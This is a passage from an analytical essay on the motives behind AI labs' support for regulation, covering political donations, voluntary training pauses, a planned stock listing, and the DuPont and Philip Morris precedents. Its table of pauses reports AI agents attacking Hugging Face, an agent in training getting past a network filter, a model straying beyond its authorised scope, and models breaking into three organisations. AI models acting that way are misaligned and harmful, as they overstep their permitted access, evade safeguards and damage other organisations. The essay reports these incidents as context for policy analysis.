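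Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future in 2025. They each gave the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that these were personal gifts and that the company doesn't direct Leading the Future. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among those who advised on creating the group. His involvement makes it harder to believe that the company and the group were unconnected, but it doesn't mean the Brockmans' donations came from OpenAI.

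Brockman later dropped a planned second gift of $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In a message to OpenAI's staff, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he said the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". This is unusually direct evidence for the reputation motive, because a senior executive gave the group's effect on colleagues as a reason to stop funding it and didn't claim to have changed his mind about regulation.

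Both networks also became more cautious as AI grew unpopular with voters. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the New York race of Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. But by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

### Pauses and delays

A frontier lab gives up more by delaying its work than by making statements or donations. Labs have slowed their own work several times when no law required it. These slowdowns affected pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and reinforcement learning, in which it then improves by trial and error. The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models isn't one of these cases, because the government forced it.

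| Action in 2026 | What came before it | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and held its largest planned run until August 28 | Its agents' July attack on Hugging Face | The attack, but not the length or extent of the pause |
| OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools in September | An agent in training got past a network filter | OpenAI's announcement |
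| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | That the release didn't happen |
| Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | The break-ins, but not the pause |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | No single incident that the company has named | Almost nothing |
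| Anthropic planned a 14-day wait before internal use of a much more capable model | No single incident that the company has named | Nothing yet; embedded evaluators could check it |

No official ordered OpenAI to act, but it was responding to trouble. A company whose agents have just attacked another company has ordinary reasons to stop and fix the problem, including the risk of lawsuits. The two-week pause shows that OpenAI would accept a delay to contain a known failure, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would slow down before one happened.

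The shelved release is better evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on September 28, less than a month after OpenAI began releasing the previous Astra model. OpenAI found a problem in its own tests and gave up a product launch, although the agents' behaviour over the summer had made a further failure much more damaging. Outsiders could see that OpenAI didn't release the model, but not how bad the test results were or whether the model was commercially ready.

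Anthropic's six-week delay could have cost more than any of the donations. An idle cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about $19 million in value a week, or about $115 million over six weeks. The actual cost could be close to zero if the chips did other work, or much higher if the company lost its lead. Without the original schedule, outsiders can't tell a deliberate delay from a late start. thezvi quotes Amodei's claim that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

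The 14-day wait is less disruptive, because researchers can keep using the previous model. It is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Such a short wait is consistent with a lab's worry about a race, but a lab that wanted credit for caution might also choose a period short enough to cause little disruption.

Voluntary delays pose a problem for the race argument. If a leading lab can pause for six weeks and stay ahead, delay matters less than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. The labs could plausibly answer that a lab can keep its lead through a delay of weeks but not months, though they haven't shown how long a delay would be too long.

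### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, because they would require its rivals to adopt practices it already has, and that Amodei will revise them if they hinder the company. He thinks this is how good intentions become warped. He also cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already be much tougher on AI companies.

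Karpf can point to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. The Illinois law also fits his account, since Anthropic said the requirements matched existing practice. But Amodei has asked for at least two things that don't obviously help his company. He wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law, and he wants the government to be able to stop a lab's training. Anthropic would be among the most likely targets because it develops some of the most capable models.

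The planned share sale makes his statements harder to interpret. Reuters reported that by October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing stock-market listings that could be among the largest ever. Karpf notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who expected that much growth would dislike a law that could stop Anthropic's next model, so a chief executive who cared only about the share price would probably have kept quiet. But investors also fear accidents and lawsuits, and a reputation for safety might reassure them. They may also doubt that Congress will pass the strictest proposals.

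A prospectus could be better evidence of a lab's motives than an essay. American securities law requires a company selling shares to describe the important risks to its business, and the company can be liable if it misleads investors. If Anthropic told investors that the rules it supports would barely affect its sales but would hold back challengers, Karpf's argument would be much stronger. If it warned them that those rules could block one of its major releases, the claim that Amodei asks only for what benefits Anthropic would be hard to maintain.

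### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying gases in refrigerators and spray cans. It resisted strict limits for years, though in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that the chemicals endangered health. It also looked for substitutes but cut back that research around 1981, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost several times as much, and few customers would have paid extra while CFCs were legal.

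A rule could create those customers. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was better placed than most competitors to make replacements. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the prospect of a market for these replacements shaped DuPont's support for regulation. DuPont also had reason to want a treaty because, without one, the United States might have restricted only American producers.

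DuPont's support for regulating CFCs had limits. In 1986 it wanted to restrain the growth of CFC production, not end production. In early March 1988, six months after governments had agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production, DuPont's chief executive told three senators that the science didn't justify a dramatic cut. Later that month, after a scientific panel led by NASA found that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

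DuPont gained a market for more expensive chemicals, but the public benefited far more. Governments later turned the planned cut into a near-total ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin-cancer deaths among Americans born before 2100. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

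### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes when it began to support regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) around 2000. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also backed the bill, much like the Baptists in Yandle's theory. Philip Morris's main competitors, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Protection Act".

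The nickname was partly justified. Limits on advertising make it harder for a small brand to take smokers from a famous one. The law also required new tobacco products to get FDA authorisation, but exempted those already on sale in February 2007. It barred the agency from banning all cigarettes or requiring the removal of all their nicotine. Marlboro's market share stayed a little above 40% for the next decade.

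Philip Morris had reasons for seeking tobacco regulation beyond protection from competitors. *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) uses internal documents to show that the company's bad image was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale, and that the company hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and help it in lawsuits. An AI lab has to satisfy nearly the same audiences, including investors, politicians, employees and courts.

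The public gained something, but it is hard to say how much. The law banned fruit and sweet flavours and misleading labels such as "light". *Influence of the Flavored Cigarette Ban on Adolescent Tobacco Use* (Courtemanche, Palmer and Pesko, 2017) estimates that the flavour ban cut teenagers' likelihood of smoking cigarettes by 17%, but also finds that more teenagers used cigars and menthol cigarettes, which the law had left on sale. Smoking among American adults fell from about 21% in 2009 to 12% in 2022, but it had been falling since the 1960s, and Congress had raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack a few months before it passed the law.

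One effect of the FDA's authorisation rules looks like protection for established products. Since the agency applied those rules to e-cigarettes in 2016, a new vaping product has needed an approval that older Marlboros never needed, even though it is probably less harmful than a cigarette.

### A sponsor's motive and a rule's merit

DuPont and Philip Morris both had strong commercial reasons to support regulation, so their motives can't explain why the ozone treaty did so much more good than the tobacco law. The content of the rules explains more. The treaty limited the harmful product itself. Governments could count how much each country produced, and they tightened the limits as independent scientists learned more. The tobacco law left the harmful product on the market and made it harder for alternatives to enter.

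Knowing a sponsor's motive still helps legislators decide which provisions to check. It also helps them predict what the sponsor will do later, when regulators fill in the details and compliance starts to cost money. A company that supported a law mainly for its reputation may quietly lobby to weaken it once the public loses interest.

A rule's value doesn't depend on why a lab supports it. If an evaluator in Massachusetts found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the warning would be equally valuable whether Anthropic had supported the law out of fear, to inconvenience Google or to impress investors. Amodei may sincerely believe that labs should wait 60 days before they use a new model internally, but whether the wait would prevent an accident depends on what they could learn about the model in that time.
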